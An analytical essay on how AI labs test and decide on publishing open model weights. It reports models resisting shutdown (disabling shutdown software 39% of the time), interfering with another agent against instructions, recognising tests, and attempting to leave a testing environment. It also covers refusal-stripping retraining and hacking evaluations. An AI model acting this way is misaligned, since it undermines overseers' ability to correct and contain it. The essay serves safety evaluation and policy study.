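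Mistral monitored the public API and gave selected security testers deeper access, and it could have held the weights back if those testers had found something alarming. But in its changelog, Mistral said only that the weights were "coming soon" and didn't name a result that would prevent their release. Mistral therefore doesn't pass either, although its case for a safety motive is stronger than Moonshot's.

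Meta's April post refers to a framework that sets thresholds for deployment, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports the company's statement that Muse Spark Open met release criteria based on its scaling framework. DeepSeek has also written down conditions for publishing weights.

The test has weaknesses. A lab can pass by naming a condition so extreme that no current model would meet it. A lab with no stated condition might still withhold the weights after a shocking discovery, and an API-only period gives it the chance to do so. Moonshot and Mistral may have had unpublished internal rules. Failing the test shows that outsiders have no good evidence of a safety delay, but it doesn't show that the lab didn't care about safety.

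A lab could also reply, quite plausibly, that it delays the weights both to earn money and to look for dangers. The vLLM developers listed safety work and the commercial launch among the things that keep a lab busy at the same time, and income from the API can help pay for testing.

But because a lab can also profit from holding back the weights, it is more important that it say in advance what would make it do so. Suppose Moonshot had cancelled K3's publication on 26 July, citing a danger found in testing. It would also have remained the only seller of K3, and customers could reasonably have wondered whether safety or profit mattered more. If Moonshot had published its condition for cancelling on 16 July, customers could have compared the finding with that condition.

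## What can be tested before the weights are published?

A condition for cancelling a release is useful only if somebody can find out whether the model meets it before the weights are published. What testers can find out depends on the access the lab gives them. Anyone with an account can test a model through its public API. A lab can also let chosen testers use a version with some safeguards switched off, or give them the weights so that they can retrain the model as an attacker might.

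The most useful test before an open-weight release is to run the model as an attacker would, without the lab's filters and retrained to stop refusing. Customers of a public API never have access to this version.

| Access | What testers can measure | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | How the hosted model behaves for ordinary customers, safeguards included | What it could do without those safeguards, and whether the published files will hold the same model |
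| Special access with safeguards off | Abilities that filters or refusals would otherwise hide | How much further training would add |
| The files | How the model runs outside the lab's servers, and what it can do after retraining | What someone with more money, better data or later tools could get out of it |

### What the public API shows

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the group ran 34 evaluations between 4 and 25 October 2026. The model acted as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. The researchers tested whether it would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. DeepSeek gave them no funding, free computing or private access.

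In one set of tests, the researchers warned the model of an imminent shutdown, and it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The model still did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including blackmail scenarios.

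A company that uses the model can respond to these results by including an explicit instruction about shutdown. The results are less informative about downloaded copies, because DeepSeek may add instructions or filters on its own servers, and an outside tester can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from those and how much from the weights.

Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Having the weights would not remove that problem, but it would let researchers look inside the model for signs of it. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outsiders have limited access to the internal mechanisms of closed models and can examine open-weight models more thoroughly.

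Fangcun began testing 13 days before DeepSeek released Flash-1017, the version named in the study, on 17 October. The Reuters report that The Straits Times and Geo News (2026) carried doesn't explain the gap. Since Fangcun had only public access, it may have spent those days on earlier versions, which it needed for comparison anyway. In that case, it had only eight days with Flash-1017. Or DeepSeek may have put the new version on its API before announcing it.

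The weights of an earlier version were probably also public before the study's tests began, since a copy of DeepSeek's model card for V4.1 Flash was online by 10 September. The study is better evidence of what outsiders can learn from an API in three weeks than of how a check before publication works. Use of the model also spread faster than the findings. According to Fangcun, developers ran about 33.6 trillion tokens through Flash-1017 on OpenRouter in the week after its release, more than through any other model there. Geo News reported the results on 27 October, ten days after the release.

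The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July, seven days after Moonshot opened the API and four days before it posted the weights.

The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks. In each, the model starts with a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to develop a working attack. K3 scored 32%, including credit for intermediate steps, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

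The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would probably be harder to attack.

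The institutes also compared K3 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps on the network. K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for deciding whether to release K3's weights, because people could already download GLM-5.2. It helps in judging the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools.

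K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the hosted model probably showed much of what an unmodified download could do in the same tests. But UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests because of K3's "hosting setup", and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, which leaves a wider margin of error than for other models. They didn't explain why the hosting was a problem. One possible reason is that whoever runs a server can read the questions sent to it, and a government may not want to send secret tests to a foreign company. The institutes also reported no attempt to retrain K3, so an attacker who did retrain it might get further than they did.

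### Switching the safeguards off

A public API is much less useful for measuring a model's abilities when the model refuses tasks. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading closed models, scored near zero because they refused to perform parts of the task, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Those scores show that the safeguards worked, but they show very little about how well the models can hack. In their comparison, UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off.

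Testing an open-weight model with the lab's filters switched off shows what a downloader gets on the first day. The model's built-in refusals remain, and they can hide an ability just as a filter can. To find such abilities, testers need a version that the lab has trained to refuse less. The lab can offer this version through a private API without sharing the weights.

Mistral planned something similar for Large 4. When the preview opened, Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer safety restrictions before the public release. ITPro reported that the weights would follow after security tests were complete. After the release, Mistral said testing with governments and corporate users had helped it improve the model, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large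 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

The press accounts describe the testers only by type and give none of their results, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried retraining the model or found a reason to delay its release. According to News.at, Mistral says ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand their hacking abilities, but this doesn't establish that ENISA tested Large 4 before the weights came out. Mistral also supplies a specialised version to partners such as Orange Cyberdefense, but these partners may be customers rather than testers.

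One finding became public at the launch. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it, according to Cybernews. It is hard to judge how serious this was without knowing what the model was trying to do or how often it tried.

Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate of any open model. News.at describes these as requests about cyberattacks, but *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) gives the figure as an average over three tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, which cover harmful requests more broadly. The average could hide a weak result on one of them. At that rate, about one malicious request in 30 still gets through, and a patient attacker can make many requests.

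The choice of test also makes a large difference. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives refusal scores for Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, and eight other models. All nine score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, so that test hardly separates them. On the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, their scores range from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. A model can also do well on such tests by refusing too much. On FORTRESS's harmless requests, Fable 5 scored only 55.1%, compared with 95.9% for Inkling.

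A refusal rate is useful to a company that plans to run the model unmodified, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who has trained the refusals away.

### Retraining the model before others can

Even without retraining a model, testers learn more from its weights than from an API. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones, running the DeepSeek weights locally instead of using the company's API, so the answers came directly from the weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reported that, with publicly known methods of getting around refusals, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the US models. When CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on rented chips and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that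 it had set the model up correctly.

CAISI could do all this because DeepSeek had already published the files, so potential attackers had them too. Before publication, only the lab and the people it trusts can test this way.

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models with access to the weights before publishing them. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety testing (Lin and Wu, 2025, *OpenAI delays open-weight model as Chinese rivals close in*). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, a little over three weeks later.

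The same month, OpenAI released a worst-case fine-tuning study, in which a developer trains its own model further to estimate how dangerous others could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would change the model first. The researchers therefore assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training equipment and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played that attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training tools on the larger of the two models.

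The researchers first made a version of the model that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability, and then trained the model further in biology and hacking. Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After the training, it scored above the roughly 20% that the researchers estimated for human experts.

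The retrained gpt-oss did less well at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it scored below the experts even after training on that kind of task. The researchers also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, in which the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

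Further training hardly improved the model's hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 practice challenges, but its scores on harder ones changed by no more than the margin of error. On simulated networks, both it and o3 failed every time unless they received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which extra hacking practice did not fix.

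OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also reported that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

This is stronger evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate, but it has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They had little training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against considering only marginal risk, because successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

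OpenAI filtered some hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several other biology-related sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. This doesn't refute the evidence that more thorough filtering works, since OpenAI cut back those other sources without removing them. But it does suggest that a lab should measure the effect of its filtering before relying on it.

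The result also depends on which attacker the researchers assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before testing, developers should describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A hostile state may have more of all six than the attacker OpenAI assumed, while a lone amateur would have far less. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A worst-case study comes closer than other tests to showing safety, but only against attackers no more capable than the one it simulates.

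### Inkling, and testing without a public API

Thinking Machines used a similar method for Inkling, and added outside testers. It published the model's weights on 15 July 2026, without an API-only period. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026), posted on 31 July, describes the company's own tests, the early access it gave four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities.

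Each outside organisation tested for different risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI tested how the model responds to vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. The company's own tests included harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

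Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. According to the model card, the company also tested versions with refusals suppressed, and the released model occasionally complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play.

Thinking Machines' card gives only the conclusions of the weapons and hacking tests, in a few sentences, and Willison found it much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs. Without scores, it is easier for outsiders to see that the design was sensible than to check the conclusions. By contrast, OpenAI published enough about gpt-oss for readers to dispute individual comparisons. Thinking Machines did name its four outside testers and say what each looked for, which is more than the press accounts give for Mistral.

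By contrast, Thinking Machines previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 15 July and planned to publish the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July, 15 days after the preview.

Inkling shows that a lab can bring in outside testers without opening a public API first. A public API adds a much larger and less predictable group of users, and testers the lab did not choose. UK AISI and CAISI could publish an unwelcome result about K3 without being Moonshot's partners. A lab that relies only on private testing can choose its testers and may influence what they publish.

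A public API can't replace private retraining tests. Some APIs offer fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines sells that service for its own models, so outsiders could in principle run a worst-case study through an API. But the provider would have to let them train the model for harmful tasks, which its rules for ordinary customers will probably forbid. The lab therefore has to run such a study itself or invite someone else to do it.

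### When the lab publishes a different model

All these tests rely on the tested model being the one people will download. The tested version of Mistral Large 4 wasn't, because three weeks of training followed the preview.

Mistral reports that the published model scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. That is 13 points more than the preview, which must have scored about 28%, so the published model completes nearly 50% more tasks.

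A test of the preview could underestimate the published model in cybersecurity, the field where people most wanted reassurance. Suppose a security researcher found in the preview's first week that it could complete half the steps of a simulated attack. That result would be accurate for the preview, but the published weights might complete more. Attackers also work through command lines, and Mistral says the extra training improved defensive cybersecurity, which draws on many of the same skills as attacking.

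The extra training may also have made the published version refuse harmful requests more reliably than the preview did, since Mistral says it adapted the safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how far the earlier results still apply without testing both versions. They can no longer test the preview, because Mistral replaced it on its API and did not publish its weights.

DeepSeek's V4 Flash also changed after its preview. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that independent evaluators found the refreshed model much better than the April preview at carrying out tasks as an agent. DeepSeek had published the preview's weights in April, so a researcher who had kept them could compare the two versions directly.

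Even OpenAI ran its worst-case study on a near-final checkpoint rather than the exact model it published. The researchers describe the checkpoint as having similar abilities, but note that their scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card. A small difference late in training is probably acceptable if the lab then repeats a few important tests on the final version. If three weeks of training raise a major score by 13 points, the lab needs to retest much more.

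The simplest remedy is to stop training before the API-only period begins and publish the same checkpoint that the API served. Mistral would then have had to either preview the model later or publish a weaker one. It could also have finished training first and kept the final version on the API for two or three weeks before releasing the weights, which would have delayed the release.

### How the tests fit into the waiting period

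The known durations can be set against the time that labs allowed. The table runs from shortest to longest.

| Test or waiting period | Days |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3: API opening to the UK and US institutes' results | 7 |
| Fangcun: release of Flash-1017 to the end of testing | 8 |
| Kimi K3: API-only period | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro: API-only period | 12 |
| Inkling-Small: preview to weights | 15 |
| Fangcun: whole study | 21 |
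| Mistral Large 4: API-only period | 23 |

UK AISI and CAISI completed a narrow test of hacking within 11 days, but they had to leave out other tests. Moonshot then had four days to study their findings before its deadline. That might be enough time to decide to cancel a release, but probably not to retrain a model of K3's size and test it again.

A study as long as Fangcun's would not have fitted into either of Moonshot's API-only periods. It would have fitted into Mistral's 23-day period with two days to spare, but only if testers accepted that the model was changing. If Mistral's three weeks of extra training began when the preview opened on 6 October, they ended around 27 October, two days before the weights came out. Testers may have seen intermediate versions, but they would have had at most about two days with the final one.

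It isn't clear how long a worst-case study of what an attacker could make of a model's weights takes. In OpenAI's study, SecureBio finished its analysis before Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and the researchers then compared gpt-oss with K2 in their other tests, so the study took longer than the gap between SecureBio's tests and the release. But a lab can start such a study as soon as it has a nearly finished model, without waiting for the API to open. Moonshot or Mistral could have begun weeks before the public release and used the API-only period to repeat the most worrying tests on the final weights.

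## How do labs decide whether weights may be published at all?

A test result can stop a release only if someone has decided which results are bad enough. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a general rule for this. The rule sorts each new model into one of three levels by comparing it with existing models, and requires special justification before the weights of the most capable ones are released. Thinking Machines follows a looser rule of choosing the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

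Both companies ask whether a new model is more dangerous than what people can already download. That's a sensible question, but labs that ask nothing else could release a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy in its website's transparency centre, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 3 December. The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area rather than by its overall benchmark ranking. This matters because a model can trail the leaders in general and still be worryingly good at one task, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame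 (2026).

In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier, meaning the most capable models, open or closed. The table follows IT之家's account.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Before DeepSeek opens the API | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Release permitted | Release permitted |
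| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce the risk, and explicit approval | The same, plus a guardrail-free evaluation; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record of it |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. According to Exame's glossary, the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek has taken precautions. A very capable model can therefore still have a margin if the precautions work.

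An internal ethics committee at DeepSeek gives approval at L2, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The table's entry for an L3 API is short, but DeepSeek presumably requires at least as much at L3 as at L2.

The guardrail-free evaluation tests a model with the service-layer safeguards switched off. IT之家 lists it only under L2, whereas TechNode says it is required for every open-weight candidate. TechNode's version makes more sense, because if DeepSeek tested a model only with its filters on, the model could look weaker than it is and end up at L1, where the policy requires little else.

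OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing before testing it. The press accounts mention no such requirement for DeepSeek's test, so the test could still underestimate what an attacker could do with the weights.

### An invented model, approved for the API but not for download

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model called Heron. On a biology test, the strongest open-weight model scores 55 and Heron scores 48, so Heron is L1 in biology. On a hacking test, the strongest open-weight model scores 40, the best closed model scores 70 and Heron scores 72, so Heron is L3 in cyber. It is L1 in manipulation and loss of control.

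The L3 in cyber requires a red-line analysis no matter how harmless the model is in biology, so DeepSeek can't average these results. Suppose one of the red lines is the ability to help a person with no hacking skills break into a well-defended company network.

DeepSeek considers the API first, asking testers to attempt the attack through the hosted service with the filters and monitoring on. The filters block most requests, and staff close the testers' accounts before any tester gets far into the network. The company decides the remaining risk is well below the red line and approves the API.

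DeepSeek then switches off the filters and monitoring and repeats the test. An unskilled tester now breaks into the network in three of ten attempts. This result crosses the red line, so Heron has no safety margin and DeepSeek withholds the weights.

The two decisions about the same model are consistent because the API includes protections that a download would lack. Exame reports that approval for the website or API does not automatically authorise publication of the files. DeepSeek writes in the policy that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions.

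DeepSeek could still publish something later. Inc. Russia lists three options for a model without a sufficient margin: delay it, replace it with another version, or limit some of its abilities. For example, DeepSeek could train a version of Heron without material on hacking, much as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. If that version scored 50 on the hacking test, it would be L2 and need the committee's approval. If it scored 38, it would be L1 and DeepSeek could publish it.

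This might not work. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning, and that dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly. DeepSeek would therefore have to retest the new version.

Heron's customers would meanwhile have to use DeepSeek's servers, a serious loss for companies that keep confidential data on their own machines. Inc. Russia suggests that such customers could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Those who stayed would depend more on DeepSeek's paid service, so DeepSeek would gain commercially from a finding that Heron was too dangerous to publish, although it would also risk the openness that made its models popular.

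### How firmly the policy binds DeepSeek

DeepSeek has now put in writing what would stop it from publishing weights, which Moonshot and Mistral did not do for their 2026 releases. However, DeepSeek still has considerable discretion over whether to publish.

The accounts disagree about how strict the L3 rule is. IT之家 and TechNode both report that DeepSeek cannot publish L3 weights without a recorded margin. But Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, quotes a passage of the policy that says only that the release may be stopped. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, uses similarly soft wording. Publishing Heron would break the policy on the stricter reading, but on the softer one DeepSeek could publish it without a margin and still claim to have followed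 its own rules.

DeepSeek also sets its own red lines. According to Actualno, the company bases them mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. Delo.ua adds that DeepSeek acknowledges a lack of consensus in various fields, describes its rules as a precaution in the absence of settled regulation, and plans to revise them. DeepSeek is candid about this, and it is reasonable to take precautions before experts agree. But a red line based on judgement is much easier to move than a score on a named test, especially when the company has an expensive model ready to release.

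The same company sets the threshold for publishing weights, measures how close a model is to it, and keeps the record. Whether outsiders can check any of this is a separate problem.

It is too early to know how the policy works in practice. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not announced the closure of any particular model. Delo.ua reports that the company still intends to keep its weights open because it thinks this improves transparency, gives users more control over their data and speeds up research. The first real test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish a model that reaches L3 in one of the four areas.

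The new policy is still a change from common practice among Chinese developers. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Some of the 857 may be minor variants that didn't need their own tests, but that is unlikely to fully explain the low share. As the press describes it, even the new policy requires DeepSeek to document its margin internally but not necessarily to publish it.

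### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines set out its release rule shortly after publishing Inkling's weights. At each step, it aims to choose the most open option the evidence supports, then use what it learns from that release to decide on the next. It considers whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" (the people and organisations that would have to defend against misuse) is ready.

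DeepSeek's levels, as the press describes them, have no equivalent of the second question. If a model is good at finding flaws in a widely used program, publishing its weights is less dangerous once the program's maintainers have fixed those flaws and most users have installed the update. Thinking Machines concludes that a developer may later be able to publish the weights of a model that it has to hold back today.

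To build defences, people need to work with capable models, but each expansion of access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Thinking Machines would therefore widen access in stages:

- Selected defenders get the model through an API, so that they can find and fix weaknesses early.
- Vetted defenders can also fine-tune it to build protective tools. The company gives the example of the winners of a US government contest, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
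- Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings.
- The public gets monitored access, which lets the developer see how people misuse the model while it can still respond.
- Anyone can download the weights.

A developer doesn't have to go through all of these stages or reach the last one. Thinking Machines says progress should depend on what the developer learns about the model and its surroundings. It also wants developers to move through the stages quickly, since lessons from one generation of models may be out of date when the next arrives.

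Fine-tuning access is a middle stage in which customers train the model on their own data, which gives them much of the benefit of having the weights. They can do more harm than through an ordinary API, but the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in recommending this stage because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. The argument is still sound, as long as the provider monitors what its customers train.

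The company skipped most of these stages with Inkling. This is consistent with its rule, because its tests had suggested little added risk and so supported the most open option from the start. The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as evidence that "supports" an option.

Thinking Machines calls its post a high-level framework and says it hasn't settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should stop the process or how to measure readiness. It has promised a more detailed version with stop conditions. Until then, two careful people could apply the rule to Heron and disagree. One might want to limit access to vetted users because Heron hacks so well, while the other might support publication, arguing that most companies could patch the flaws in time. DeepSeek's levels are cruder, but both people would at least know from them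 that Heron needs a red-line analysis.

### Who has to produce the evidence

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, also proposes releasing models in tiers rather than choosing simply between open and closed. Developers would open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks, which puts the burden of proof on them.

DeepSeek's default changes from one level to the next. At L1, it may publish the weights unless something unusual comes up, but at L3, on the stricter reading, it must keep them private unless it can demonstrate a margin. This saves effort because the company does the most work on the models most likely to be dangerous.

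The strict standard is hard to apply. A developer can seldom promise that built-in safeguards will hold after people download a model. It could more plausibly show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that defences outside the model would limit the harm. But if a regulator demanded strong evidence of this for every small model, a university might give up on publishing a modest one, even though people could already download many better ones.

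Delaying or refusing to release weights also hinders safety research. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are by studying open weights. They found, for instance, that they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single direction in its internal activity. Vetted access could preserve some of this research, but it would exclude anyone the developer didn't know or didn't trust.

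*Beyond the Binary* also lists ideology, precedent and commercial pressure as bad reasons for openness. Precedent is awkward for DeepSeek's L1. A lab that publishes a model because a stronger one is already public is relying on what other labs have done. The lab can reply that it is judging the risk and not just following custom, since attackers already have something better. Whether that reply works depends on the idea of marginal risk.

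### Marginal risk

As a formula, the marginal risk of a release is a difference:

marginal risk = risk if the lab publishes − risk if it doesn't

The second term is rarely zero. A model may explain how to write a phishing email, but so do many websites, and a criminal who couldn't use this model would use another. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argued for this standard in 2024. It asks analysts to identify a specific threat, consider how serious it already is and how well existing defences work against it, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse.

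Comparing a new model with those already available helps labs avoid withholding it needlessly. Suppose a lab builds a model that gives some help with hacking, but less than one that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the lab withholds it, attackers lose almost nothing, while hospitals and researchers lose a model they could have run privately. An absolute rule against publishing any model that helps with hacking would cause that loss for very little gain in safety.

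DeepSeek's L1 is a simple version of marginal risk, because it compares scores. But a model can score lower than an existing one and still add risk. Thinking Machines says it is "important but not sufficient" for a model not to advance the most dangerous abilities available. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or ability to handle images and sound could make harmful abilities easier to use.

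K3 needs at least about $500,000 of hardware to run. DeepSeek's comparison would put a model that is slightly worse at hacking than K3 but runs on a gaming PC at L1 in cyber. Yet that model would let many more people use those abilities on private hardware, where no host could watch them, so the marginal risk could be large even though more capable models already exist. A better comparison would be with what people can already do with the same money and skill.

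The comparison is also fair only if the lab gives both models the same treatment, including any retraining. OpenAI did not do this when it compared gpt-oss with rival models.

### Each release raises the baseline

A more basic problem is that the standard changes each time a lab uses it. Suppose open models create a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and every lab refuses to publish a model that would add more than 0.5 percentage points. If ten labs then each publish a model that adds 0.4 points, the yearly chance rises to 5% even though every lab followed the rule. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning when they published their worst-case study of gpt-oss.

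The baseline for hacking can move quickly. In the network test by UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, averaged 11 steps, K3 averaged 17 and the leading closed US models averaged 28.5. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the best open-weight result therefore rose by six steps, about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models.

If DeepSeek's policy had been in force and had relied on this test alone, K3 would have been L2 in cyber. Another model that completed 14 steps would have been L2 on 26 July and would have needed a red-line analysis and approval. On 28 July the same model, though just as dangerous, would have been L1, and DeepSeek could have published it without either.

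The gap between open and closed models depends on what one measures. On ExploitBench, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which the most capable models reached in about half the tasks. A lab would judge K3 to be well on its way to the frontier if it used the network test, but far behind if it counted only complete exploits. The level DeepSeek assigns to a model could therefore depend on which benchmark DeepSeek chooses, and a lab in a hurry would have a reason to choose the more convenient one.

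The gap also determines how wide a range of abilities L2 covers. When open models are far behind, the range is wide enough for a developer to improve its models several times before reaching L3. As open models catch up, L2 gets narrower. If the best open-weight model ever equalled the best closed one, L2 would disappear, and a small improvement would take a developer straight from L1 to L3.

The upper boundary moves too. If a closed lab builds a model that is much better at hacking than Heron, Heron falls from L3 to L2. But attackers may have gained nothing, because the closed lab could keep its model behind filters or limit it to a few partners. A model that the public can't freely use would then have weakened the presumption against DeepSeek publishing Heron's weights. This makes no sense in terms of marginal risk, which should be measured against what attackers can get rather than the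 best model anyone has built.

A better argument for the upper boundary is that nobody has much experience with models beyond the frontier, so their dangers are harder to predict and a lab has reason to be more cautious. Some of that caution may become unnecessary as experience with such models grows. The argument supports examining L3 models more closely, but it doesn't show that a model once classed as L3 is now safe to publish.

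### Can a lab use marginal risk without the ratchet?

DeepSeek's rule offers some protection against a steadily rising baseline. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open-weight model, so releasing it can't raise the highest ability available in open weights. Only L2 and L3 models can do that, and DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis for those. If the company keeps its red lines fixed, they could stop a series of small increases in ability that each look harmless compared with the last.

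DeepSeek's red lines restrict only DeepSeek, though. If another lab publishes a model that crosses one, that model becomes the new reference. According to IT之家, L1 requires no red-line analysis. DeepSeek could then publish anything slightly weaker as L1 even if it also crossed the line, which would in effect let the least careful lab set the standard for the others.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes one earlier approach to release as "based on a moving target", tied to internal frameworks and without outside oversight. Within weeks, it adds, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, and the earlier lab's careful testing did not oblige them to test as carefully.

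A defender of marginal risk can reply that DeepSeek's restraint would achieve little once the other lab's model was out. The reply is strong when the two models are substitutes, with similar costs and abilities, because the harm then comes from the first release and the second lab would give up the benefits of openness while preventing almost no harm. The reply is weaker if the second model is cheaper or easier to retrain. It also assumes that the first model stays in wide use, which it may not if platforms remove it.

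Another reply is that defences improve along with models, so a higher baseline of ability needn't mean more harm. Open models help, since defenders can use them to find flaws in their own systems. But defences improve faster in some areas than in others. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, though many customers will be slow to install it. Protection against a new biological threat could take much longer. A lab that relies on this reply should be able to point to existing defences, but Thinking Machines concedes that it doesn't yet know how to measure them.

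The most practical fix is to combine marginal risk with a fixed limit. OpenAI did this when it judged gpt-oss against its own "High" threshold as well as against other open-weight models. DeepSeek could similarly require a short red-line analysis at L1 also. Most L1 models would pass quickly. If one crossed a red line, the company would have to explain why a stronger public model made its own release acceptable, and consider cost and ease of use as well as scores.

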